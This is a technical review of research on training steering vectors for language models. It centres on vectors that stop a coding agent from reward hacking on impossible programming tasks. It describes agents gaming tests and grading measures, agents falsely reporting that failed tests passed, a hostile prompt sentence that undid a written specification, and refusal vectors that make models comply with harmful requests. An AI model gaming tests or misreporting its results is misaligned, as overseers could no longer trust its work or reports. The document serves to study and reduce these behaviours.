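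The paper also trains the steering factor s together with the vector v, whereas earlier methods trained only v. Vectors trained with s fixed at 1 hardly worked. A better recipe draws s at random from a list at every training step, then tests 14 values of s for each finished vector and keeps the one that produces the best text.

Training s as well is delicate because each step changes the product s · v in three ways:

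Δ(s · v) = Δs · v + s · Δv + Δs · Δv.

Bao and colleagues require each term to stay about as large as the entries of h, whatever the length n of the residual stream. Otherwise the product s · v could explode, or either s or v could stop learning. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each number by roughly its learning rate whatever the size of the gradient, so they can calculate how the terms grow with n. The requirement holds if the product of the two learning rates does not depend on n and neither part's starting size grows faster with n than its learning rate. They therefore make the starting value of s and its learning rate proportional to √n, and the starting entries of v and their learning rate proportional to 1/√n. In a stream of 2,500 numbers, s might start at 50 and the entries of v at around 0.02, so the entries of s · v start at around 1.

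The theory gives the scaling but not the constants, so Bao and colleagues searched for them once for each model and layer. They estimate that the search saves more work than it takes after about 55 vectors, but they count a whole training run as the same amount of work as testing one steering factor.

*Steering Language Models by Promoting Desired Outputs and Suppressing Undesired Ones* evaluates the vectors on AxBench, a benchmark that gives a model ordinary instructions and checks whether the steered answers include a chosen concept. Another language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The table shows average overall scores for vectors trained with cross-entropy, over 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen.

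| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| full-sequence vector, factor chosen afterwards | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| full-sequence vector, factor trained | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| prompt-only vector, factor trained | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| written instruction, no vector | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

Training the factor accounted for most of the gain on the smallest model and about half on the other two. Prompt-only vectors did better still with a preference loss, scoring 0.80, 0.91 and 1.10. On Gemma-2-9B, a written instruction still clearly outperformed every vector.

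In a smaller comparison with ten concepts per model, adding the vector to the whole prompt gave the highest concept scores but poor overall scores. Steering only the first two and last two prompt tokens gave the best overall scores on all three models, and steering eight tokens did no better. A developer cannot simply apply a full-sequence vector to four tokens, because full-sequence and four-token vectors for the same concept point in quite different directions. Their cosine similarities are below 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

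Prompt-only steering did much less damage to the models' arithmetic. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of a set of school maths problems. Steering with vectors for unrelated concepts reduced this to 7% when the vectors acted on the full sequence and 78% when they acted only on the prompt. Halving the steering factor of the full-sequence vectors raised accuracy to 82%, but made them easy to override. When the user told the model to avoid the concept, the overall AxBench score was 0.91 for full-sequence vectors at full strength, 0.15 at half strength and 0.71 for prompt-only vectors.

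Bao and colleagues also claim a 37-fold reduction in computation, which is the ratio of 148 steered tokens to 4. The reduction has no practical importance because, by their own figures, adding a vector to a token takes less than a millionth of the computation the model uses to process that token.

The influence of four tokens can fade in a long prompt. The maths prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and on Gemma-2-2B the score for the concept's presence was 0.33 with prompt-only vectors, against 1.18 with full-sequence ones. On Qwen2.5-32B the two were level. The coding agent's runs reach about 80,000 tokens, and it may decide to hack long after the prompt, so these results give little reason to expect that a prompt-only vector would restrain it. Bao and colleagues also trained their vectors only to add concepts. They suggest that a version that both promotes and suppresses concepts would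 need a separate steering factor for each.

### How an added vector reaches the output

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced full-sequence refusal vectors through three chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B). Adding such a vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. They computed difference-in-means vectors for all three models. For Gemma and Llama, they also trained one vector with cross-entropy and one with a preference loss.

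At each generated token where steering changed the model's choice, they estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the change. About 10% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect on the logits. The three kinds of vector worked through largely the same connections, even though their directions were rather different, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. The set of connections found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while a random set twice as large reproduced less than 10%. Vectors trained with different losses may therefore work through the same connections when applied at the same layer. However, they tested only one behaviour and one layer per model, and none of the vectors was trained with an unlikelihood loss.

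Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. With Llama's difference-in-means vector, 9 of the 3,072 numbers were almost enough to make the model comply with another set of harmful requests.

To separate the effect of attention patterns from that of values, they ran each model twice for every new token, first without steering to record the attention patterns, then with steering while forcing the model to use the recorded patterns. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the input to the values or from the input to the feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. The table shows how much each change reduced the effect of steering. The effect is measured by the share of requests the model complied with, averaged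 over harmful and harmless requests and the three models.

| What steering could no longer change | Loss of effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| attention patterns | 9 |
| attention values | 64 |
| attention values, direct contribution of the vector only | 47 |
| feed-forward networks, direct contribution of the vector only | 45 |

With the vector subtracted, Gemma complied with 80% of harmful requests. This fell to 74% when the attention patterns were frozen and to 6% when the values were frozen, so within attention, the vector acts almost entirely through the values. The feed-forward networks matter about as much as the vector's direct contribution to the values, but the study examines them less closely.

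The algebra of attention helps explain why attention patterns matter so little. A head computes its values by rescaling the residual stream and multiplying it by a fixed matrix, so an added vector contributes the same vector, apart from the rescaling, to the value at every position. The attention weights sum to one, so averaging these identical contributions gives the same result wherever the head attends. Cheng and colleagues call a head's resulting output the steering value vector. For several heads, the vocabulary words closest to it included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never", even where the words closest to the trained vector were unrelated fragments.

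The argument does not apply to prompt-only steering, where only a few positions contain the vector and the attention weights on those positions determine how much of it each new token receives. Full-sequence vectors can change the attention patterns a great deal, even though their effect hardly depends on those patterns. In a single example on Gemma-2-2B, Bao and colleagues found that a full-sequence vector made some heads almost ignore the user's instruction and attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text, while a prompt-only vector left the patterns close to normal. If this is common, holding the patterns fixed during full-sequence steering might preserve more of the model's abilities, but it would require running the model twice for every token.

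## How is one steering vector trained on both losses, and what has it achieved?

Meek and colleagues applied both losses to the simplest intervention, a single vector at a single layer. They credit the underlying idea to Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), whose method they changed in three ways:

- They train one vector on a whole collection of examples, instead of one vector per example.
- They stop training on each completion separately once its loss reaches a target.
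- If the vector will cap activations in use, they also train it through the cap.

### The training examples

The programming tasks come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which used a language model to alter the tests of ordinary programming tasks so that no honest program can pass them. In the version Meek and colleagues used, the tests require two different results for the same input, for instance that f(2) equal both 4 and 5. A program can pass only by cheating, perhaps by counting how often it has run and changing its answer the second time. The pass rate is therefore the cheating rate, and nobody has to judge what the agent intended. The agent may submit up to ten times and is told after each failure that the tests failed.

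Meek and colleagues started with 103 recorded runs of Qwen3.5-27B, one per task, each taking about three hours on a high-end processor. The agent hacked successfully in 42 runs. The researchers used 24 of these to build vectors and 8 to choose settings, and included the tasks from the other 10 in the final test.

Another language model, GLM-5, labelled the sentences in which the agent was hacking. Compared with human labels, GLM-5 had an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 0.784. If the two were equally common, more than a fifth of the sentences it labelled as hacks would be false alarms, and it would miss a similar share of the real hacks.

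In many of the labelled sentences, the agent only considered a hack, and in some it then rejected the hack. Suppressing those sentences could make the agent less likely to reason about hacks at all, including about why it should avoid them. Meek and colleagues therefore had GLM-5 judge the sentences a second time and kept only those in which the agent commits to the hack, including hedged ones such as "This is a hack, but it might work". This left 108 sentences from only 13 runs, so the examples are less varied than 108 sentences from separate runs would be.

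Each of the 108 sentences is an undesired completion. Its prompt is the latest user message and the agent's reasoning in that turn up to the sentence. The prompt omits earlier messages, tool calls and tool outputs because whole runs would have been too long to train on. The vector is therefore trained on much shorter contexts than the ones it is later used in.

The researchers wrote six desired completions, the one quoted earlier and five variations on it, and used the same six every time. All six reject hacking and say that the agent will submit its work if the task is impossible. The undesired completions are the agent's own words. A vector could lower the loss partly by making the agent more likely to produce the researchers' phrases, so only tests of its behaviour can show whether it has become more honest.

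### When training stops pushing

The objective doesn't simply add the two losses. For a steering vector v, it is

J(v) = Σ max(0, L⁻ − 5)² + Σ max(0, L⁺ − 5)²,

where the first sum runs over the hacking sentences, with their unlikelihood losses L⁻, and the second over the honest sentences, with their cross-entropy losses L⁺. The function max(0, L − 5)² is a squared hinge. It is zero while a completion's loss is below 5 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones), and above that it grows with the square of the excess. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient of L multiplied by 2(L − 5), so completions far from the target pull hardest on the vector.

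The table shows how this works for a ten-token hacking sentence in which each token has the same probability given the tokens before it.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the sentence | Unlikelihood loss | Multiplier on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 23.0 nats | 36 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 9.2 nats | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.01% | 5.1 nats | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.00001% | 2.2 nats | 0 |

Training pushes a token's probability down hard at 0.9 but has almost stopped by 0.4. At that point, the agent would write this exact sentence about once in ten thousand attempts. But if it did begin the sentence, each next token would still have a 40% chance, and greedy decoding would choose that token wherever no alternative was more probable.

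The target applies to the whole sentence, so each token's probability must fall further in a longer sentence. If a sentence has twenty equally probable tokens, each probability must fall to about 0.22 for the total loss to reach 5 nats. The vector must also make the agent less likely to finish a hacking sentence it has already begun, because blocking only the first token would leave the loss too high. If the first of ten tokens fell to a probability of zero and the other nine stayed at 0.9, the loss would still be 20.7 nats.

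A cross-entropy loss of 5 nats on an honest sentence means that the sentence has a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 150. The desired completion "I should not reward hack. If this task is impossible, I should honestly submit" has around 17 tokens, so its tokens would need an average probability of about 0.75. A much lower target would make no sense, because the six honest sentences compete as completions of the same prompt. Even if the agent always wrote one of them, with equal chances, each would have a loss of log 6, or 1.8 nats. At 5 nats each, the six together take up only 4% of the probability, leaving 96% for other completions.

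Meek and colleagues apply the target loss to each completion, rather than to the total, to keep training from driving some examples into incoherence. Suppose training on two sentences stopped only when their average loss fell to 5 nats. If one sentence stayed at 9, training could still reach that average by pushing the other down to 1, well past the suppression it needed. With separate targets, the second sentence drops out when its loss reaches 5, and training continues only on the first. A sentence that has dropped out rejoins if its loss later rises above the target.

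The squared hinge also replaces the weight α, which balanced suppression against promotion in the simpler objective. Each hacking sentence comes with six honest ones, so there are six promotion terms for every suppression term. The influence of each side then depends on how far its completions are from the target, and both can start far from it. Ten tokens of the agent's own text have an unlikelihood loss of 46 nats if the model gives each a probability of 99%, and a 17-token honest sentence has a cross-entropy loss of 39 nats if its tokens average 10%. No table or appendix in the paper includes a vector trained on only one of the two losses, so the results don't show whether suppression or promotion contributes more.

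### Twenty-five steps

Training starts from a random vector of length one at layer 35 and takes 25 steps with the Adam optimiser, using all the examples at each step.

The version for addition is trained with a learning rate of 0.3, and after each step the software shortens the vector to a length of 24 if it is longer. These settings imply that the vector reaches its full length almost at once. Adam's first step changes each number by about the learning rate, so in a residual stream of 5,000 numbers, which is typical for a model of this size, the step has a length of about 0.3 × √5,000 = 21. After that, the random starting vector hardly matters, and most of the remaining steps change the vector's direction rather than increase its length. Meek and colleagues rescale the vector to the strength they want when they use it.

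The version for capping trains only the vector's direction, with a learning rate of 0.01. The software rescales the vector to length one after every step and keeps the threshold at −8. A negative threshold helps training start because projections onto a random direction are probably close to zero. A cap at −8 therefore changes the activations at nearly every token, and each change produces a gradient for training. A cap at +8 might change none of them, and training would then never update the vector.

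Meek and colleagues tracked the projection of the agent's activations onto their difference-in-means vector, and its highest value over the last tokens before a code edit predicted a hack better than its average did. This made capping seem promising, because if hacks follow short spikes in the projection, cutting off the spikes might be enough to prevent them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had introduced capping in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) to keep chat models within the normal range of their assistant persona. They had to cap several layers at once to see useful effects, but Meek and colleagues capped only one.

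### Results on impossible tasks

The final test used 30 impossible tasks and the 30 original tasks from which they derive. The agent had hacked on ten of the impossible tasks in the recordings, and the other 20 were drawn at random from those on which it had not. Each task was run twice, so each percentage in the table is out of 60 runs. The table shows some of the 20 steering settings tested.

| Intervention | Strength or threshold | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
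|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| trained vector, added | 12 | 0% | 88% | 77% |
| trained vector, added | 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| trained vector, added | 20 | 0% | 95% | 72% |
| trained vector, capped | −4 | 3% | 83% | 70% |
| trained vector, capped | −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| trained vector, capped | −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| difference-in-means vector, added | −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
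| difference-in-means vector, added | −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| difference-in-means vector, capped | −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| written specification in the prompt | – | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Without steering, the agent hacked in 16 of 60 runs. With the trained vector added, it hacked in none, at any of the three strengths. The 90% confidence intervals are 18–37% without steering and 0–4% with it, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the runs as independent, although each task appears twice, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion still holds.

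Honest submissions rose from 60% to 92% at strength 16, and the intervals (49–70% and 84–96%) again don't overlap. GLM-5 classified a run as honest only if the agent's last submission was a real attempt at the specification, with no hacking afterwards.

Meek and colleagues report that the vector at strength 16 "even slightly increased capabilities", with the solve rate going from 75% to 82%. This is a difference of four runs, and the intervals overlap widely (65–83% and 72–88%). The neighbouring strengths gave 77% and 72%, and one of the weakest interventions in the test, which left the hack rate at 22%, also reached 82%. The trained vector's solve rate averages 77% across the three strengths, which suggests that adding it did no measurable harm to the agent's programming.

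The capped version did worse, with an average solve rate of 66% across its three thresholds. Each of its intervals overlaps with the unsteered one, so this may also be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that capping protects ability better than addition.

Runs can also go wrong without a successful hack. With the trained vector capped at −12, the agent never hacked successfully, but only 75% of runs ended in an honest submission. The other 25% could include runs in which the agent never submitted anything and runs in which it tried to cheat but still failed the tests. When the vector was added at strength 16, only 8% of runs ended in neither a successful hack nor an honest submission. This lower share may be partly because all the desired completions mention submitting.

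### Does training beat averaging or asking?

The untrained difference-in-means vector did almost as well. Subtracting it at strength 6 eliminated successful hacks, and subtracting it at strength 4 resulted in one hack in 60 runs and 88% honest submissions. The trained vector's best rates of honest submission were 92% and 95%, but 60 runs are too few to distinguish 88% from 92%. The test therefore shows that training on completions works, but doesn't establish that it works better than using the difference-in-means vector.

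Difference-in-means steering has hurt performance more elsewhere. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, describes a similar experiment on 103 tasks from the same benchmark with another coding model. Subtracting an untrained "cheating direction" throughout the text lowered the cheating rate from 7.8% to 1.0%, but the share of tasks solved legitimately fell from 23.3% to 13.5%. That is about seven fewer hacks and ten fewer legitimate solutions. *Steering Away From Shortcuts* reports that the intervention worked only when it acted on several layers at once, as in *The Assistant Axis*. The model was also much weaker at the tasks than Qwen3.5-27B, so the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why steering hurt performance more in this one.

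The written specification is the stronger baseline. It lists nine principles and ends by telling the agent to check its plan against them before writing code and again after every failed test. With this specification, the agent hacked in one of 60 runs and solved 77% of the original tasks. These results suggest that a developer who controls the prompt gains little from a vector.

Prompts work better on some models than on others. Zhong and colleagues compared four instructions on the same kind of task. The loosest told the model to pass all the tests, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest instruction and 1% with the strictest, while the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. On harder tasks that involve several files, they also let models end a run by asking for human help. This lowered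 GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The case for steering therefore depends on what happens when someone tries to override the prompt. Meek and colleagues undid most of the specification's effect by adding a hostile sentence, attributed to the "task owner", to the user's message, even though under the specification's second principle the agent should treat any instruction that encourages gaming the tests as void. A vector acts whatever the user writes, so it may well be harder to undo, but this hasn't been tested.

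The specification can also help without being in the prompt. Hacking fell to 3% when Meek and colleagues instead added their vector for passages that cite the specification's principles. The simple average again came close to the trained vector.

### From code to prose

Meek and colleagues used 400 requests from the School of Reward Hacks dataset to test whether the vectors work outside programming. Each request is for a piece of writing and includes a flawed measure that will be used to grade it. For example, if the measure is the number of certain keywords, the model can write a useful answer or fill the page with keywords. They used 91 requests to choose new steering strengths and tested on the other 309. GLM-5 labeled which answers gamed the measure and which were degenerate, meaning empty, cut off or stuck in a loop.

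| Intervention | Strength or threshold | Gamed the measure | Degenerate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 42% | 4% | 54% |
| trained vector from the coding test, added | 20 | 23% | 11% | 67% |
| trained vector with new desired completions, added | 24 | 12% | 6% | 82% |
| trained vector with new desired completions, added | 28 | 6% | 11% | 83% |
| trained vector with new desired completions, capped | −15 | 23% | 3% | 74% |
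| difference-in-means vector, added | −24 | 28% | 1% | 72% |

The vector from the coding test transferred only partly. It nearly halved the rate of gaming but almost tripled the rate of degenerate answers. One likely reason is that its desired completions are about submitting an attempt, and these requests give the model nothing to submit. Meek and colleagues trained a second vector on completions with the submission clauses removed, such as "I should not cheat here." It reduced gaming to 12%, or 6% at a higher strength.

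The improvement shows how much the choice of desired completions matters. Both vectors were trained to suppress the agent's hacking sentences from the coding runs, and a small change to six stock phrases made a large difference in another domain. The improvement also limits the claim of transfer, because a developer who doesn't know where a model will next misbehave can't tailor the phrases in advance.

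The last increase in strength, from 24 to 28, halved gaming, but degenerate answers rose by almost as many percentage points as gaming fell, so the share of answers free of both faults only went from 82% to 83%. At strength 28, the rise in degenerate answers over the unsteered model is too large to be explained by chance, with intervals of 2–6% for the unsteered model and 8–14% for the steered one. The difference-in-means vector produced only 1% degenerate answers but left gaming at 28%.

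GLM-5 also rated each answer's quality from 1 to 5, but the results include only the rates of gaming and degeneration. An answer that neither games the flawed measure nor degenerates therefore counts as a success, even if it is dull or evasive.

In a further test using only the difference-in-means vector, the model wrote short stories whose main character faces an awkward question. Averaged over six stories, the character lied in 33% of versions without steering, 56% with strong steering towards hacking and 27% with equally strong steering away from it. But in a story about a job applicant with an inflated résumé, steering away from hacking raised the share of versions in which the applicant lied from 70% to 90%. The direction is evidently related to dishonesty in general, but subtracting it doesn't reliably make characters honest.

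### What the vector changes in the agent

A vector that stops hacking might make the agent more honest, or it might prevent hacks in some other way. One way to find out is to rank the vocabulary by how strongly the vector promotes each token, which Meek and colleagues did with the J-lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the J-lens as applying the Jacobian, then the model's final normalisation and output matrix. The Jacobian here is a matrix that estimates how a small change at one layer carries through to the end of the model.

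The token ranking makes sense for the difference-in-means vector, with "disguised", "trick" and "cunning" at the hacking end and Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct" at the other. For the trained vectors, the ranking is close to meaningless. The tokens that the added vector pushes away from include "printStats", a Chinese word that may mean "value for money" and a Latvian word for "getting acquainted". Meek and colleagues suggest that concepts occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors, and that optimisation finds solutions in the rest. Cheng and colleagues found with refusal that a vector can be hard to interpret even when its effect on the attention heads' output is clear, but nobody has traced the added vector's effect through the model.

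Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, steered a newer version of the model, Qwen3.6-27B, on impossible tasks from the same benchmark. Their vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on stories in which a task goes badly and stories in which it goes well, with no hacking in either. On one task, the unsteered agent cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the vector at a strength of 0.25, measured as a fraction of the residual stream's norm, lowered this to 39%. The agent still saw that the tests contradicted each other but kept trying honest repairs. At 0.5 it stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed.

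The usual check on ability did not detect this. At the same strength, the agent solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 runs, because an agent that wrongly assumes every test has passed does no harm when its code is correct. Standard benchmarks showed only modest losses, such as 5.8 percentage points on school maths problems. A far clearer sign was the share of replies that pointed out the contradictory tests after a rejection, which fell among runs without cheating from 99% at a strength of 0.25 to 10% at 0.5.

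The tests of the trained vector would not have caught the same failure. The solve rate comes from ordinary tasks, and GLM-5 judged whether a submission was honest from the code, not from what the agent believed about it. An agent that submitted a faithful program ten times, convinced each time that it had passed, would count as honest. The trained vector may not share this failure, since the two vectors come from different data and the trained one promotes sentences that mention impossible tasks. Someone could settle this by counting, in the recorded runs, how often the steered agent acknowledges that its submission has failed.

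Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also included a control that the tests of the trained vector lack. They steered with a random vector at a strength of 0.25, and the cheating rate did not change. Disturbing Qwen3.5-27B in an arbitrary direction probably would not stop it from cheating either. Their nostalgia vector, another control, lowered cheating from 97% to 83%, so a meaningful direction can have some effect on cheating even when its content is unrelated.

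## How do preference losses combine promotion and suppression?

A preference loss takes a desired and an undesired completion of the same prompt and depends on the difference between their log-probabilities, whereas an objective that combines cross-entropy and unlikelihood losses scores the completions separately. The margin loss in Click is a preference loss. The preference losses used for steering vectors derive from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to train a model's weights on human judgements of which of two completions is better.

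### From rewards to a loss on probabilities

Before DPO, developers usually learned from such judgements in two stages. They trained a reward model to predict which completion people would prefer. Then they used reinforcement learning to make the language model's completions earn a high reward r, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the same model before this stage. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution to this problem has a known form:

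p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

A common model of human choice puts the probability that someone prefers y to c at σ(r(x, y) − r(x, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both completions have the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and no separate reward model remains. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

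−log σ(βm), with m = log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] − log [p(c | x) / p_ref(c | x)].

Here y is the desired completion and c is the undesired one. The margin m is how many nats the log-probability of y has risen relative to that of c since training began, so it starts at zero.

The gradient combines the cross-entropy gradient on y and the gradient-ascent gradient on c with equal weight, and multiplies both by β · σ(−βm). The factor σ(−βm) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin m grows. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.1 once the margin reaches 22 nats. Plain gradient ascent has no such factor, and Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving it out could make the model's text degenerate. When they trained a model to write positive film reviews, DPO also produced more positive text at a given distance from the reference model than a baseline they call unlikelihood. That baseline raises the probability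 of preferred text and lowers that of dispreferred text without comparing the two.

### Training a vector in both directions

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, applied DPO to a steering vector and called the result bi-directional preference optimisation, or BiPO. The reference model is the same model without the vector, so training needs no second copy. Writing p_v for the probabilities with v added at every token, the loss is

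−log σ(dβ · {log [p_dv(y | x) / p(y | x)] − log [p_dv(c | x) / p(c | x)]}).

For each batch, d is randomly set to +1 or −1. If d is +1, the loss is the DPO loss with v added. If d is −1, v is subtracted instead, and the minus sign in front of the braces swaps the two completions, making c the preferred one. This is meant to make the negated vector produce the opposite behaviour.

The random sign d does not affect the loss if the vector v is added at the very end of the model and the completions are single tokens. In that case, adding v changes the difference between the completions' log-probabilities by the dot product of v with e_y − e_c. Reversing v reverses this change, but the loss also reverses its sign, so the two minus signs cancel. The random sign can make a difference only where v and −v do not have equal and opposite effects, as in the middle layers. Cao and colleagues varied the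 layer and the length of training but did not test the loss without the random sign.

They trained vectors with β = 0.1, mainly at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B-chat, on several hundred pairs of opposite answers to the same question. GPT-4 then rated the steered answers from 1 to 4 on how strongly they showed the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
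| seeking power | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| seeking wealth | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| accepting less helpful, harmless or honest goals | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| making things up | 1.17 | 1.37 | 2.64 |

These vectors moved behaviour over a wider range than two kinds of untrained vector. One kind, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages the difference in activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Cao and colleagues show why this can fail. They asked the model about hidden gold, appended the letter of the greedy answer and added the CAA vector, but the model still recommended honesty. The activation at the letter evidently did not represent what the model was about to write.

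The BiPO and untrained vectors differed most on harmful requests. A BiPO vector made the model answer 73% of the requests that it otherwise always refused, while neither untrained vector made it answer any. One attack appends optimised nonsense to the request, and subtracting the BiPO vector reduced the attack's success rate from 16% to zero.

These experiments show that training on completions can beat averaging activations, but they do not show that a preference loss is the right way to train, because Cao and colleagues did not train a vector with cross-entropy for comparison. They did compare the BiPO vector with a LoRA adapter trained with DPO. The adapter steered over a narrower range, but they trained it for 2 epochs and the vector for 20.

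*YaPO* (2026), which proposes a sparse variant of BiPO, reports that the accuracy of BiPO vectors on multiple-choice questions oscillated during training, especially when data was scarce. In its experiments, BiPO vectors still worked at large steering factors, where CAA vectors often collapsed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) applies BiPO to a model with 70 billion parameters.

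### Removing the reference model

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that the reference model limits BiPO, because a loss tied to the unsteered model discourages large changes. Steering often requires such changes, since it calls for text that the model would almost never write. One of their training examples asks what a fixed asset is in finance, and the desired answer is full of proteins and enzymes.

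The formula supports part of this argument. The reference probabilities do not depend on v, so they only add a constant to the margin, but that constant determines when the loss stops pushing the margin up. Suppose the desired text's log-probability starts 200 nats below that of the undesired text. With β = 0.1, the weight on a BiPO example has fallen to 0.1 by the time the gap is 178 nats, when the model is still far more likely to write the undesired text. Without the constant, the loss keeps pushing until the desired text is more likely.

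Their replacement is reference-free preference steering, or RePS. It builds on simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the length of the text. Let ℓ(y) be the average log-probability per token of the text with the concept, and ℓ(c) that of the ordinary answer. The loss is

−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where

- Δ⁺ = β⁺ · ℓ(y) − ℓ(c), computed with s · v added to the residual stream;
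- Δ⁻ = β⁻ · ℓ(c) − ℓ(y), computed with the component along v removed by one-sided ablation.

The first half of the loss trains the steering vector v to promote the concept when added, and the second half trains the same vector so that removing it favours the ordinary answer. LoRA and LoReFT have no single direction to remove, so their second half uses negative steering factors instead.

Dividing a text's total log-probability by its length keeps long texts from scoring lower merely because they are long. A hundred tokens with a probability of 60% each have a total log-probability of −51, while ten tokens at 10% each have a total of −23, even though every token in the longer text is more probable.

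The two weights come from the unsteered model:

- β⁺ = max(log p(c | x) − log p(y | x), 1)
- β⁻ = max(log p(y | x) − log p(c | x), 1)

The loss gives the desired text more weight the less probable it was initially. Ordinary answers are usually more probable than the desired text, so β⁻ is generally 1.

As published, these weights use total rather than average log-probabilities, which can make β⁺ very large. Suppose both texts have 100 tokens, with log-probabilities of −250 for the concept text and −50 for the ordinary answer. Then β⁺ is 200, and Δ⁺ starts near −500. When Δ⁺ is this negative, −log σ(Δ⁺) is almost exactly −Δ⁺. The promoting half therefore becomes 200 times the per-token cross-entropy of the desired text, plus a gradient-ascent term of weight 1 on the ordinary answer. In this example, RePS is close to cross-entropy training with a large weight, even though it is written as a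 preference loss.

This may be why Wu and colleagues found high cosine similarities between vectors trained with RePS and with cross-entropy for the same concept. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors differed more, with similarities of at most 0.42. Cheng and colleagues used only the promoting half of RePS, and a refusal is much more probable than an answer about finance filled with biochemistry.

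RePS also introduced randomly sampling the steering factor during training, from 2 to 20 for Gemma-2 and from 20 to 200 for Gemma-3. The norm of the residual stream increases from layer to layer. Without a factor, the steering vector's own norm must grow during training to match it, at a speed that depends on the learning rate. The sampled factor supplies most of the needed norm. Scores varied much less across training configurations when the factor was sampled.

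### Results on AxBench

For each concept, AxBench has 72 instructions with answers that contain the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini. Wu and colleagues paired each of these answers with an ordinary one. They tested every intervention on ten new instructions per concept, using five to choose the steering factor and five for scoring. They covered 500 concepts in each Gemma-2 test and 100 in each Gemma-3 test. The Gemma-3 models could write longer answers, so scores are not comparable between the two families. The table shows overall scores on a scale from 0 to 2. The Gemma-2 vectors are at layer 10 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model.

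| Intervention | Loss | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vector | BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| vector | cross-entropy | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| vector | RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | cross-entropy | 0.710 | 0.578 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | cross-entropy | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
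| LoReFT, rank 4 | RePS | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| written instruction | – | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

For steering vectors, RePS clearly beats cross-entropy on the two smaller models. On the 9B model, it closes a little over a third of the gap between cross-entropy and a written instruction. On the two larger models, it gains 0.011 (12B) and 0.041. Wu and colleagues trained each final vector only once, and repeated runs on their small development set differed by up to 0.05, so the gain on the 12B model in particular may be noise.

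BiPO scored below even difference-in-means vectors, which reached 0.297 and 0.322 in the same two tests, although Cao and colleagues had found BiPO far better than untrained vectors. The reference model may be one reason, but there are other differences. Wu and colleagues sampled the steering factor for RePS and cross-entropy but trained BiPO with a fixed factor of 1, and Bao and colleagues found that cross-entropy vectors trained that way hardly worked either. Compared with the original BiPO experiments, Wu and colleagues also used fewer training pairs (72 per concept, against about 600 for most of the original personas) and learning rates at least 80 times as high. The comparison shows that this version of BiPO fails on AxBench, but not which part of the loss is responsible.

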